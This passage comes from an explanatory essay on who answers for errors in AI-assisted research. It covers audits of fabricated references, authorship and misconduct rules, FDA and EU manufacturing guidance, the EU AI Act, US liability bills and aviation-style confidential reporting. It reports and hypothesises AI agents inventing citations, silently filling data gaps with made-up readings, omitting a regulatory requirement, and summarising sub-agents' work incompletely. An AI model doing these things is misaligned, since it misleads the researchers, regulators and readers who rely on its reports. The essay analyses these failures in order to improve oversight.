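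An editor cannot use this estimate to identify which references are false, and the researchers attribute the whole excess to language models. That attribution is plausible, because papers whose wording suggests heavier use of AI contain more unmatched references, and so do the arXiv subfields where such wording is common. The estimate is probably too low, because the researchers looked only for titles that do not exist. They also counted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so they would have missed invented titles with several citations.

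Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. A journal that looked only for wholly fake papers would miss most of the affected papers.

Existing checks stop some invented references. In August 2025, the papers that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references of those they accepted, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references still got through. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Peer review and editing seem to have removed only about 15%, a lower share than the least experienced radiologists corrected in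 the mammography experiment. Journals may have done a little better than this, because some of the references counted as invented may be real works that the databases lacked, which a journal had no reason to remove.

The other audit began with Topaz's own mistake. He and his colleagues published the audit in May 2026 as a letter to *The Lancet*. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that they found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 papers. Their software scanned about 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central made openly available between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), these papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, a number the US medical index gives each article.

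Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one fake reference:

| Period | Papers with a fake reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The share of papers with fake references rose tenfold, and the number of fake references per paper rose more than twelvefold.

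The two audits disagree widely about how common the problem is. In early 2026 the *Lancet* team found about 57 fake references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper on average, so the rate was roughly

57 ÷ (10,000 × 39) ≈ 0.015%

Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central a few months earlier was 0.27%, about 18 times as high. Much of the difference is probably because the *Lancet* team left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed number. A paper that does not exist has no such number, so most invented references should be in that group. A commenter on Retraction Watch suspects that faulty matching software at the publisher or the archive had assigned other papers' numbers to the fakes the team did find. If so, the software replaced a missing match, which would have been a useful warning, with a wrong one.

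The *Lancet* audit has other limits. Practical Neurology notes that the team estimated precision, the share of flagged references that really are fake, but not recall, the share of all fakes that the software flags. The team also could not determine the cause, and listed careless use of AI, paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers) and deliberate misconduct as possibilities. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, objected that the letter gives too little detail about its AI-assisted method, which the team validated on 500 records. The trend is more convincing than the totals, because both audits show a sharp rise from mid-2024 even though they used different methods.

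At the time of the audit, publishers had acted on about 45 of the affected papers and had taken no action on the other 98.4%. Some of the papers were only weeks old, and publishers may not have known about the fake references, so the figure is weak evidence of how they respond to complaints. It does show that publishers rarely find fake references themselves after publication.

### What authors agree to

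Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions for authorship, all of which a person must meet. An author must

- contribute substantially to the design of the work or to its data
- draft the paper or review it critically
- approve the final version
- agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

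Under the last condition, each author promises to help ensure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part of the work. A biologist who can't recalculate the statistics can still do this by taking a doubt seriously and finding a statistician. ICMJE also expects authors to know which co-author is responsible for which part, and to have confidence in the integrity of each other's contributions.

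An AI system cannot make such a promise, so ICMJE tells journals not to accept one as an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, took the same position in February 2023. COPE (2023) adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity and cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. Authors are fully responsible for what the tool produced and liable for any breach of publication ethics.

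Both bodies require authors to disclose how they used AI. ICMJE added a separate section on this in January 2026. Its *Use of AI by Authors* warns that AI output can be wrong, incomplete or biased, and that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. Many authors do not comply. Bove describes a study at one American medical journal that found AI-generated text in 36% of papers, although only 9% of researchers had disclosed it. Disclosure would not have helped much in Topaz's case, since a note about polishing grammar gives an editor no particular reason to check the references.

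The American Medical Association's journal *JAMA* goes further and bars authors from using AI to generate references, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). But Topaz was not trying to generate references, and an editor still has to check the list to find out whether an author has obeyed the ban.

The largest new penalty comes from arXiv, which holds that each person who signs a paper is fully responsible for all its contents. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors face a one-year ban if a paper contains clear evidence that they did not check a model's output. The Decoder reports that after the ban, their new submissions must first pass peer review. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that suspended authors can apply for reinstatement, and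 that the peer review requirement often depends on the reason for the suspension.

Sigurðsson says the evidence for a ban has to be "incontrovertible". Examples include references to papers that do not exist and remarks the model addressed to the author, such as a reminder to replace placeholder figures with real results. arXiv learns of suspect papers through a detection program and readers' complaints. According to Analytics Insight, a moderator must flag the paper and a section chair must confirm the evidence before any ban, and authors can appeal.

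Fortune writes that under long-standing academic norms, a single fabricated citation would in principle be grounds for rejecting a paper. Authors still submitted papers with fabricated citations to NeurIPS, and referees accepted them. Zhao and colleagues cite a count by GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, of 100 invented references in papers that NeurIPS had accepted.

### Honest error or recklessness

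An author can lose a publication over a false reference, but a finding of research misconduct can end a career. In the United States, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) enforces a federal rule on misconduct in research funded by the health department. The rule defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error. An investigator must show that a person more likely than not acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and departed significantly from the accepted practices of their field.

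The older version of the rule did not define "recklessly". Under the revised version, acting recklessly means proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*. Universities had to comply with the revised version from 1 January 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The final rule on research misconduct regulations*.

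The important words are "known" and "indifference". An author who opened all 60 references but overlooked a false one has made an honest error, because the checking shows they cared about the risk. An author who knew that models invent references, asked one for 30, and pasted them in without opening any has a much weaker defence. A newcomer who did the same without ever having heard of the problem was careless, but it is harder to say they knew the risk. That excuse is becoming less believable as journals print warnings in their instructions to authors.

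An invented reference less clearly counts as fabrication, which the federal rule defines as making up data or results. In a paper published in March 2026, Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University and David Resnik of the National Institutes of Health distinguish between references in introductions and those in systematic reviews. A false reference in an introduction is neither data nor a result. In a systematic review, the cited studies are the data, so an invented one could change the conclusion. The distinction matters in practice because review articles in the *Lancet* audit had a rate of fake references 57% higher than other papers, according to Retraction Watch.

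Other unchecked AI output fits the rule more easily. Suppose a researcher has seen an agent fill gaps in the lake data with invented readings, and the next time it does so, publishes them without checking. Those readings are made-up data, and the researcher ignored a known risk. A paper that still contains a model's instruction to fill in the real numbers would be strong evidence of indifference.

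The definition may also cover supervisors. Bloomberg Law suggests that universities consider whether a senior researcher who failed to supervise a junior one properly was indifferent to a known risk. A laboratory head who gives one researcher twelve AI-generated analyses a week to approve might face that question.

ORI has not written a separate standard for AI. Ankura's *The research integrity challenge behind ORI's new AI guidance* describes ORI's 2026 guidance as technology-neutral, which leaves each university to decide what counts as accepted practice. In a field where nobody opens the references a model supplies, an author could argue that not opening them was no significant departure from accepted practice.

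Journals can correct a paper without waiting for a finding of misconduct. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct includes an element of intent and that institutions, not journals, decide whether it occurred. For work under the federal rule, recklessness is enough. Commentators disagree about what a journal should do in the meantime. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of *JAMA* journals, argue in a commentary on the *Lancet* letter that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted, partly because this would make other authors check more carefully. Resnik and Topaz would retract a paper only if the reference is central to its conclusions.

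Resnik and Topaz have the better argument. A retraction means readers should not rely on a paper, and a fake citation for a sensor's accuracy may not affect the measurements. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fake references. But a fake reference suggests that the authors were careless, and a journal could reasonably ask them to recheck the whole paper before it publishes a correction. One paper in the audit had 18 fake references out of 30, and it would be hard to trust the rest.

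### Why keep the rule, and why it is not enough

The main advantage of holding authors accountable is that a reader who finds an error knows whom to ask, without having to work out whether a model, a co-author or a typesetter introduced it. Authors are also well placed to prevent such errors, since they decide what goes into the reference list and can open each paper before they cite it.

The rule also gives authors a reason to check, though a weaker one than the length of arXiv's ban suggests. Suppose that an author thinks there is a 5% chance that a paper contains an invented reference, and a 2% chance that arXiv would notice it. The expected penalty is

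0.05 × 0.02 × 365 days ≈ 0.37 days

or about nine hours of suspension. Checking 50 references at two minutes each takes an hour and 40 minutes of actual work. An author who cares only about the ban might reasonably skip the checking, since most people can do without arXiv for nine hours. If arXiv caught half of all invented references, the expected ban would be about nine days. Better detection would therefore do more than a longer ban, which could also be unfair to the few people it caught.

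Enforcement is currently weak. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's policy but warned that it may be impossible to enforce at scale. ORI usually announces about ten findings of misconduct a year, but it had announced only two in 2025 with two weeks of the year left, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025). ORI was never meant to deal with thousands of papers, most of which probably involve no misconduct.

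Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of invented references is highest for single authors and small teams, and falls sharply as teams grow. This is evidence against the concern that when everyone on a large team is accountable for the references, each person may assume that somebody else has checked them. Larger teams may have more people who notice an unfamiliar title, but they may also have more experienced members or use AI differently.

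References are unusually easy to check, but a clinician on a research team may have no way to tell whether the team's statistical model is right, and holding the clinician equally accountable does not change that. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* acknowledges that ICMJE's criteria are not always practical when contributors come from many disciplines. AI makes this harder because it lets a small team produce work that once needed a specialist, so there may be no author who can judge it.

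arXiv's version of the rule is particularly hard on co-authors, because each one takes full responsibility individually. The Decoder reports concern that someone could list researchers as co-authors without their knowledge and expose them to a ban. Even a genuine co-author who contributed one measurement could become a moral crumple zone for a colleague's careless use of a chatbot. An appeal helps only if the section chair can find out who did what.

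### Saying who checked what

Journals could get that information before anything goes wrong. Many already publish a statement of who designed the study, collected the data and wrote the text. ICMJE encourages such statements, and since January 2026 editors may also ask which authors had access to the data and took part in the analysis, as ICMJE (2026) sets out. A journal could add a line about verification. For the lake study, it might read:

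> Researcher A opened all 52 references and found the passages that support the claims. Researcher B compared the analysed table with the raw sensor log. Nobody has checked the ice-cover model independently.

The last sentence would be the most useful to readers and probably the hardest to get authors to write. If a journal rejected every paper that included such a sentence, authors would soon stop including it. Authors can also claim checks they did not make, but a specific false statement is easier to investigate than a general promise of accountability.

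Naming the person who checked the references should not release everyone else from responsibility. If the lake paper's statement were wrong, both researchers would still have a duty to help correct it. But an investigator could start by asking A what they compared, and would have no reason to suspect B of ignoring the references. The statement therefore works best as an addition to ICMJE's fourth condition, which keeps someone answerable for errors that nobody was assigned to check for.

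### Automatic checks at submission

Topaz and his colleagues recommend that publishers verify references automatically before peer review begins. Zhao and colleagues' figures give an idea of the work involved. Their first database search failed to find 4.9% of references, which would be two or three in a paper with 50. After the cleaning steps, 1.54% remained, or fewer than one per paper. If 0.27% of references are invented, at most about one in six of those that remain would be fake:

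0.27 ÷ 1.54 ≈ 0.18

A journal that automatically rejected papers with unmatched references would mostly punish honest authors, especially those who cite small or non-English journals that the databases cover poorly. But it would take little effort to send the author the one or two doubtful references and ask for a link or a copy. The publisher Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends articles back to their authors when references raise concerns, and usually rejects an article if more than a small proportion of its references are problematic.

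The check should use the cited publisher's own record where possible. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, so a fabricated reference can appear there too. A registered identifier is a better test, provided someone compares the title and authors it leads to with those in the reference. Looking up the paper is also cheaper and more reliable than relying on agreement among models. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same citation, which still leaves about one wrong citation in 23.

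Authors can also avoid much of the problem by switching to academic search tools. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from such tools and concluded that the tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to check each citation. He found that they still sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it does not support.

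Automatic checks can easily establish that a paper exists, but their main limit is that somebody still has to read it to find out whether it says what the author claims. Hosseini considers inaccurate or biased citations a bigger problem than fabricated ones, and Zhao and colleagues think they are more common and harder to detect. If journals start to advertise that they have verified every reference, readers may assume that someone has also read the cited papers.

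### Verification debt

*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, November 2026) proposes a way to deal with such claims before researchers start writing a paper. It defines verification debt as the checking that researchers still have to do before they can rely on a claim, method or result. An unchecked idea creates debt once someone uses it to design an experiment, support another claim or make a decision, but not while everyone treats it as provisional.

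For example, the lake researcher can note a model's statement that the sensors stay accurate for ten years without acting on it. If the researcher then decides not to recalibrate the sensors because of it, the statement becomes a premise of the study. Every later result depends on it, and each one makes a correction take more work.

Celik and Al-Hashimi propose mapping these dependencies in what they call a topology. It records questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes, with arrows showing how each depends on others. Each entry shows whether a person or an AI system contributed it and whether someone has checked it. Important entries also name a responsible reviewer. At certain points, called decision gates, the team must either finish the relevant checks before going on or have an accountable person explicitly accept the remaining debt.

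On this map, a source does not support a claim until someone has read it and found the evidence there. That rule would catch both invented references and real papers that the author has misunderstood. If the sensor claim turned out to be false, the arrows would lead to every result that needed rechecking. If a claim lies outside the team's expertise, it cannot pass the gate until a suitable reviewer has examined it. This is better than asking an author to vouch for work they cannot judge.

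The map would take time to maintain. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest that AI agents could draft it if people correct it and decide what counts as verified. But an agent that failed to notice an assumption in the analysis could also leave it off the map, and a reviewer who worked only from the map would miss it too. In the original lake study, nobody had thought about the days with failed readings, so the map might never have listed them. The proposal is also untested, and a trial would have to show that teams using it catch more errors than teams that spend the same hours checking their work.

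Accepting debt could also become routine. A laboratory head with a deadline could accept all of it at every gate, just as the overworked researcher could approve all twelve analyses. The difference is that the record would name the head and list what nobody had checked. Journals could ask for that list at submission and send it to the referees, who would then know what to check in their limited time.

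## Drug laboratories, developers and accident investigators: other ways to assign accountability

Journals hold authors accountable because authors put their names on the paper. Other fields assign accountability differently. In a drug factory, a quality department can reject a document or a batch, whoever produced it. Some US legislators want AI developers to be liable for certain things their models do. In aviation, accident investigators are not allowed to apportion blame, which courts and regulators handle separately.

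### The drug maker whose AI agent left out a requirement

In October 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The investigator saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. The firm said it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each drug.

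The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, cites the firm for not checking that these documents were accurate and met the manufacturing rules. Purolea had also sold drugs without process validation, which means showing that a process reliably makes a product of the right quality. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

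A reviewer who read the agent's documents for mistakes might have missed this one, because every sentence in them could have been correct. To find it, the reviewer would have had to list what the regulations require and look for each item. Oppenheim's AI reviewers similarly began with a list of known obstacles to a theory of quantum gravity.

If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent. US rules give this unit the authority to reject procedures, specifications and finished batches as well as approve them, a power that the researcher with twelve analyses to sign may not have had. But Purolea's quality unit had also failed at ordinary tasks, such as making sure that someone reviewed batch records before drugs left the building, and giving such a unit AI output to review as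 well would achieve little.

The firm and its owner are responsible for all of this. The FDA regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, which remains responsible for its drugs regardless of its contracts. The FDA did not explicitly apply this principle to AI agents, but the result was the same because it asked nothing of the agent's developer. The published letter does not name the agent, so other firms that use the agent cannot learn from the letter that it may leave out process validation.

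The FDA's letter to Purolea allows firms to draft documents with AI if they review the results. It does not ban AI or create a new rule. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, reports a lawyer's view that the FDA is not against AI. Purolea had already stopped making drugs when the FDA sent the letter, but some of its products were still on sale.

### What the EU's draft Annex 22 would require

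European regulators are writing more detailed rules. *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft, would become part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, a working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of drug inspectorates.

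The draft is strictest about critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these, a manufacturer should use only models that do not learn during use and that always give the same output for the same input. This excludes large language models. In less critical work, a manufacturer may use them if qualified and trained staff are responsible for making sure the output is suitable.

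A model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still be wrong every time, but its behaviour in a test is a better guide to its behaviour in the factory, and an investigator can reproduce its failures. Reproducing a failure is harder with AI agents, because repeating a run can give a different result.

The letter and the draft divide the reviewing as follows:

| What needs review | Who reviews it or answers for it | Where the requirement appears |
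|---|---|---|
| Procedures, specifications and other output from an AI agent | An authorised person in the quality unit | FDA letter |
| The description of what a model is for, and the scores it must reach | An expert in the manufacturing process, before testing begins | Draft Annex 22 |
| Records of a model's training and testing, including a supplier's | The manufacturer | Draft Annex 22 |
| Language-model output in non-critical work | Qualified and trained staff | Draft Annex 22 |
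| Advice from a model that the firm has tested less because a person makes the decision | The operator, whose performance the firm monitors | Draft Annex 22 |

The last row is unusual and sensible. A firm that relies on a person to catch a model's mistakes has to monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to check every output. The firm can't reduce its testing of the model and just assume that the operator will catch its mistakes.

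A model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the firm has to know how good that process was, which can take a lot of data. If inspectors catch 85% of 300 cracked vials in a test, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. A model that catches 87% in a test of the same size might still be worse than the inspectors.

The draft also says that people who have seen the test data should not help to train the same model. If a firm is too small to separate these roles, someone who has seen the data may help with training only alongside a colleague who has not. Whenever the model, the surrounding system or the process changes, the firm must consider whether to test again and justify any decision not to.

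*When an AI agent runs the analysis, who signs the record?* (2026), an article by the software vendor Kivo, reads the draft as making a model's supplier responsible for compliance. This looks like a misreading, because PIC/S expects the manufacturer to have and review the documentation whether it trained the model or bought it.

The draft rules may still change. EMA (2026) received about 1,300 public comments on them and expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. The consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* gathered expert evidence on the guidance in June and July. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing the exclusion of language models from critical work. The draft was still not final in August, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026). The final version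 would still be guidance, because manufacturers' binding duties come from EU legislation.

Both documents are about manufacturing quality and do not govern research in general. A university chemist who publishes an agent's analysis without reading it breaks neither. Other rules cover the safety studies and clinical trials that a company submits to get a drug approved. Kivo discusses the letter and the draft in connection with Claude Science, Anthropic's software for researchers, but concedes that most organisations would class the early design of a gene-editing experiment as non-critical. A research laboratory could still copy the quality unit by giving someone who did not produce a result the authority to stop its publication.

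### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many industries and divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them in their work. The Act entered into force in 2024, according to EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026). Its requirements for human oversight apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain products.

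Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26 the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. These duties have not yet taken effect because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

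Article 26's requirements resemble Passi and Singh's conditions for meaningful oversight, but they do not mention time. A hospital could give a well-trained radiologist full authority over an AI system but only 20 seconds to review each scan. A court or regulator might decide that "support" includes enough time, but the Act would be clearer if it mentioned time explicitly.

Research falls outside these duties for two reasons. The Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, which would normally cover a protein model that a university builds for its own experiments. A commercial chatbot is not exempt, even when a scientist uses it, because its developer did not make it only for science. But the oversight duties apply to the scientist only if the use is high-risk, and analysing lake temperatures is not on the Act's list of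 high-risk uses.

A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A university team could therefore develop a diagnostic program without meeting the high-risk requirements, but the provider would have to meet them before selling it to hospitals. The exemption protects experimentation, but it also means that the Act requires nobody to check the published accuracy figures that attract a hospital's interest.

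### Should the developer pay?

A deployer can often do little about a flaw in the model itself. The SAFE AI Act, a US proposal, would put more of the burden on developers. Targeted News Service reported on 2 December 2026 that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released it as a discussion draft, which is a text for comment and not a bill before Congress.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes draft legislation that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, and would require the models to meet federal safety standards. The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer could therefore have to pay for what a model did after deployment, even if the model had passed every test.

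The sponsors had announced their plans in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. They promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and said states could adopt stronger protections. The draft has one Republican sponsor and may never become law. If it does, Hashim and colleagues expect most of its measures to take effect only 18 months later.

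In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has written a model bill with strict liability for catastrophic harm, meaning that a victim would not have to prove the developer careless. The bill exempts universities and companies that deploy AI models. It also cancels contracts that make others cover a developer's liability. Without that clause, a developer could use its terms of service to pass the cost back to a university.

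The RISE Act, a Senate bill from 2025, took nearly the opposite approach by offering developers protection from some lawsuits if they disclosed information about their models. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* explains that doctors and lawyers would remain liable for how they used AI in their work.

These rules attach to different things:

| Rule | What it attaches to | Who answers |
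|---|---|---|
| FDA manufacturing rules | The organisation's procedures and products | The manufacturer |
| Draft Annex 22 | The type of model and how the organisation uses it | The manufacturer |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | The system's intended use | The provider for its design, the deployer for supervision |
| SAFE AI Act draft, safety standards | The model | The developer |
| SAFE AI Act draft, liability | The outcome, if a model acts against a third party | The developer |
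| Future of Life Institute's bill | The outcome, if it is catastrophic | The developer |
| RISE Act | The professional's conduct | The doctor or lawyer who used AI |

None of these approaches seems to fit the lake study. It was not a high-risk use of AI, did not involve drug manufacturing, and did not end in catastrophe. An agent that drops cold days from a table hardly acts against a third party the way one that breaks into another company's computers clearly does. For a false result like this one, the main rule is still that authors answer for everything.

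Making developers liable for every wrong result would be a poor solution. Damages for a false belief about a lake are hard to calculate, and laboratories might check less if they expected the developer to pay for their mistakes. But a developer can fix a flaw once for all its users, who would otherwise each have to discover it and work around it. There should therefore be a way to report a flaw to the developer and get an answer, even when nobody has grounds to sue.

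### Accident investigators who may not apportion blame

Aviation has had accident investigators for decades. The rules for their investigations are in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which is maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Under the annex, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Any proceedings that do apportion blame should be separate from the investigation.

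The country where an aircraft accident happens normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built may each appoint a representative, and so may the airline's home country. Investigators can therefore draw on the manufacturer's knowledge without letting the manufacturer run the inquiry. They can issue recommendations but cannot order anyone to follow them. A country that receives a recommendation has 90 days to explain how it is responding or why it will not act.

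Annex 13 restricts the use of certain records for purposes other than accident investigation, including cockpit voice recordings, statements people gave to the investigators, and the investigators' own analysis and opinions. A pilot who admits to being distracted helps prevent the next accident, but might stay silent if a prosecutor could easily obtain the statement.

A designated authority in each country can still release a protected record if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. In the US, the safety board's accident reports cannot be used in lawsuits for damages, but its investigators' factual reports can. A prosecutor can also gather evidence outside the investigation, such as by examining the wreckage or questioning the pilot again.

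People can still go to prison or lose their jobs after an accident. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in airspace controlled from Zurich, killing 71 people. German investigators found that staffing at the air traffic control company contributed to the accident, as its managers had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. The investigators left the question of guilt to the courts, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of the company's employees of negligent homicide.

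### Confidential reports, and where their protection ends

An investigation usually begins after something has gone badly wrong. To learn from smaller mistakes, regulators need people to report them. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early towards Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning on to TWA's.

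The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme. Pilots had reason to hesitate before reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish a pilot.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with a name and contact details on a detachable strip. Analysts may call with questions. They then date-stamp and return the strip, and remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can deal with it. The system has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed who sent one.

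People who file reports get two kinds of protection. Under its own rules, the FAA cannot use a report, or information derived from it, to take action against the person who sent it. And if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can record the violation but will not normally fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This second protection applies only if the pilot reported within ten days and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent, and must not involve a crime or an accident or reveal that the pilot is unqualified.

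Reports of crimes and accidents get neither protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. A pilot can therefore safely report landing without clearance by mistake, but not falsifying a maintenance record.

The reports can't show how common a mistake is, because people choose whether to send them. They are most useful for discovering that a problem exists, as the United crew's account would have been.

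### What a similar body would need for research

Shared flaws are the best reason to create such a body for AI-assisted research. If a popular model silently filled gaps in data and caused one wrong result in every 1,000 analyses, a laboratory that runs 100 analyses a year would have this problem about once in ten years, and would probably treat it as bad luck. But 10,000 such laboratories would produce 1,000 wrong results a year. Someone who received reports from even a few dozen of these laboratories could see the pattern.

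The body would first need logs that show more than the final answer. Kivo warns that when one software agent delegates work to others, the record is often just the coordinating agent's summary. That summary may omit the specialist agents' choices and the mistakes that a reviewing agent corrected before anyone looked. A useful log would contain the original data, every instruction and tool call, the model versions, the approvals, and what each reviewer had received. Laboratories would have to decide how to protect patients' data and unpublished ideas in these logs.

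Investigators also need access to the model that made the error. Developers replace models often, and a test on a newer one may not reproduce the error. Even with the right version, an investigator may have to replay the work many times to reproduce it. Developers could keep retired models available to investigators for a fixed period, although this would require money and computing power.

The last requirement is the authority to address developers as well as users. The FDA dealt only with Purolea, which could change its own procedures but not the agent. Accident investigators can address both users and manufacturers. After the Emirates accident at Melbourne, both the airline and Airbus made changes. A research body could recommend that a laboratory compare row counts and that the developer make its agent report every missing value. It might not need the power to give orders if the laboratory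 and the developer had to reply publicly within 90 days.

*Catastrophic Liability*, a 2025 paper on the risks of frontier AI, highlights the aviation industry's rigorous validation by third parties. Validation can find faults before a model's release, but investigators would still be needed for faults that appear only when a particular laboratory combines the model with its own data and habits.

Congress is considering a bill that partly resembles this. The FRONTIER Act, another of Representative Trahan's bills, included a confidential channel through which developers and members of the public could report incidents. But the July text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a critical safety incident as theft of or tampering with a model's weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in certain ways. That definition would not cover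 a model that invents lake temperatures without disclosing it. *Congress moves at tech pace* also criticises the bill for creating the channel without protecting whistleblowers. Trahan has since revised the bill.

NASA's experience suggests that reports about research should not go to a funder, a university's misconduct office or an AI developer. A researcher would hesitate to admit a mistake to an organisation that could withdraw a grant, and a developer has a commercial interest in not publicising its model's failures.

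Errors are also harder to keep confidential in research than in aviation. When a pilot reports having flown at the wrong altitude, the flight is over, and nobody else needs to know which one it was. A false paper stays in use until someone corrects it, so readers have to know which paper it is. The body could keep the account of how the error happened confidential, but protect only authors who promptly and publicly correct the result.

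### Does protection make people careless?

Protecting people who report their errors can weaken deterrence. A researcher who knows that reporting an error will prevent punishment may spend less time checking their work, and an institution may encourage staff to file reports instead of fixing its procedures. Victims may also feel that nobody has been held responsible for the harm.

Defenders of confidential reporting usually reply that punishment does little to prevent honest mistakes, because people don't decide to make them. But fear of punishment can lead people to hide their mistakes. The protection covers only the report and inadvertent errors, so the authorities can still punish fraud, recklessness and anything else they can prove from other evidence. Aviation's five-year condition also means a careless pilot can't use the waiver repeatedly.

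This answer is weaker for research. Pilots have a strong reason to be careful even without penalties, because they are on the aircraft. A researcher may gain a publication from a false result and suffer no harm from it. The body would need a rule for people who skip an obvious check to save time, since that is not simply an honest mistake. It could refuse protection to anyone who certified a check they had not made.

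Exchanging protection for reports is worthwhile if the reports prevent more errors than the protection causes. If laboratories make 20,000 errors a year and protection makes them careless enough to add 2%, the reports have to prevent more than 400 errors a year. Repairing the gap-filling flaw would prevent 1,000. A report about one researcher's typing mistake would prevent far fewer, so the case for protection is much stronger when the error came from a tool that thousands of laboratories use.
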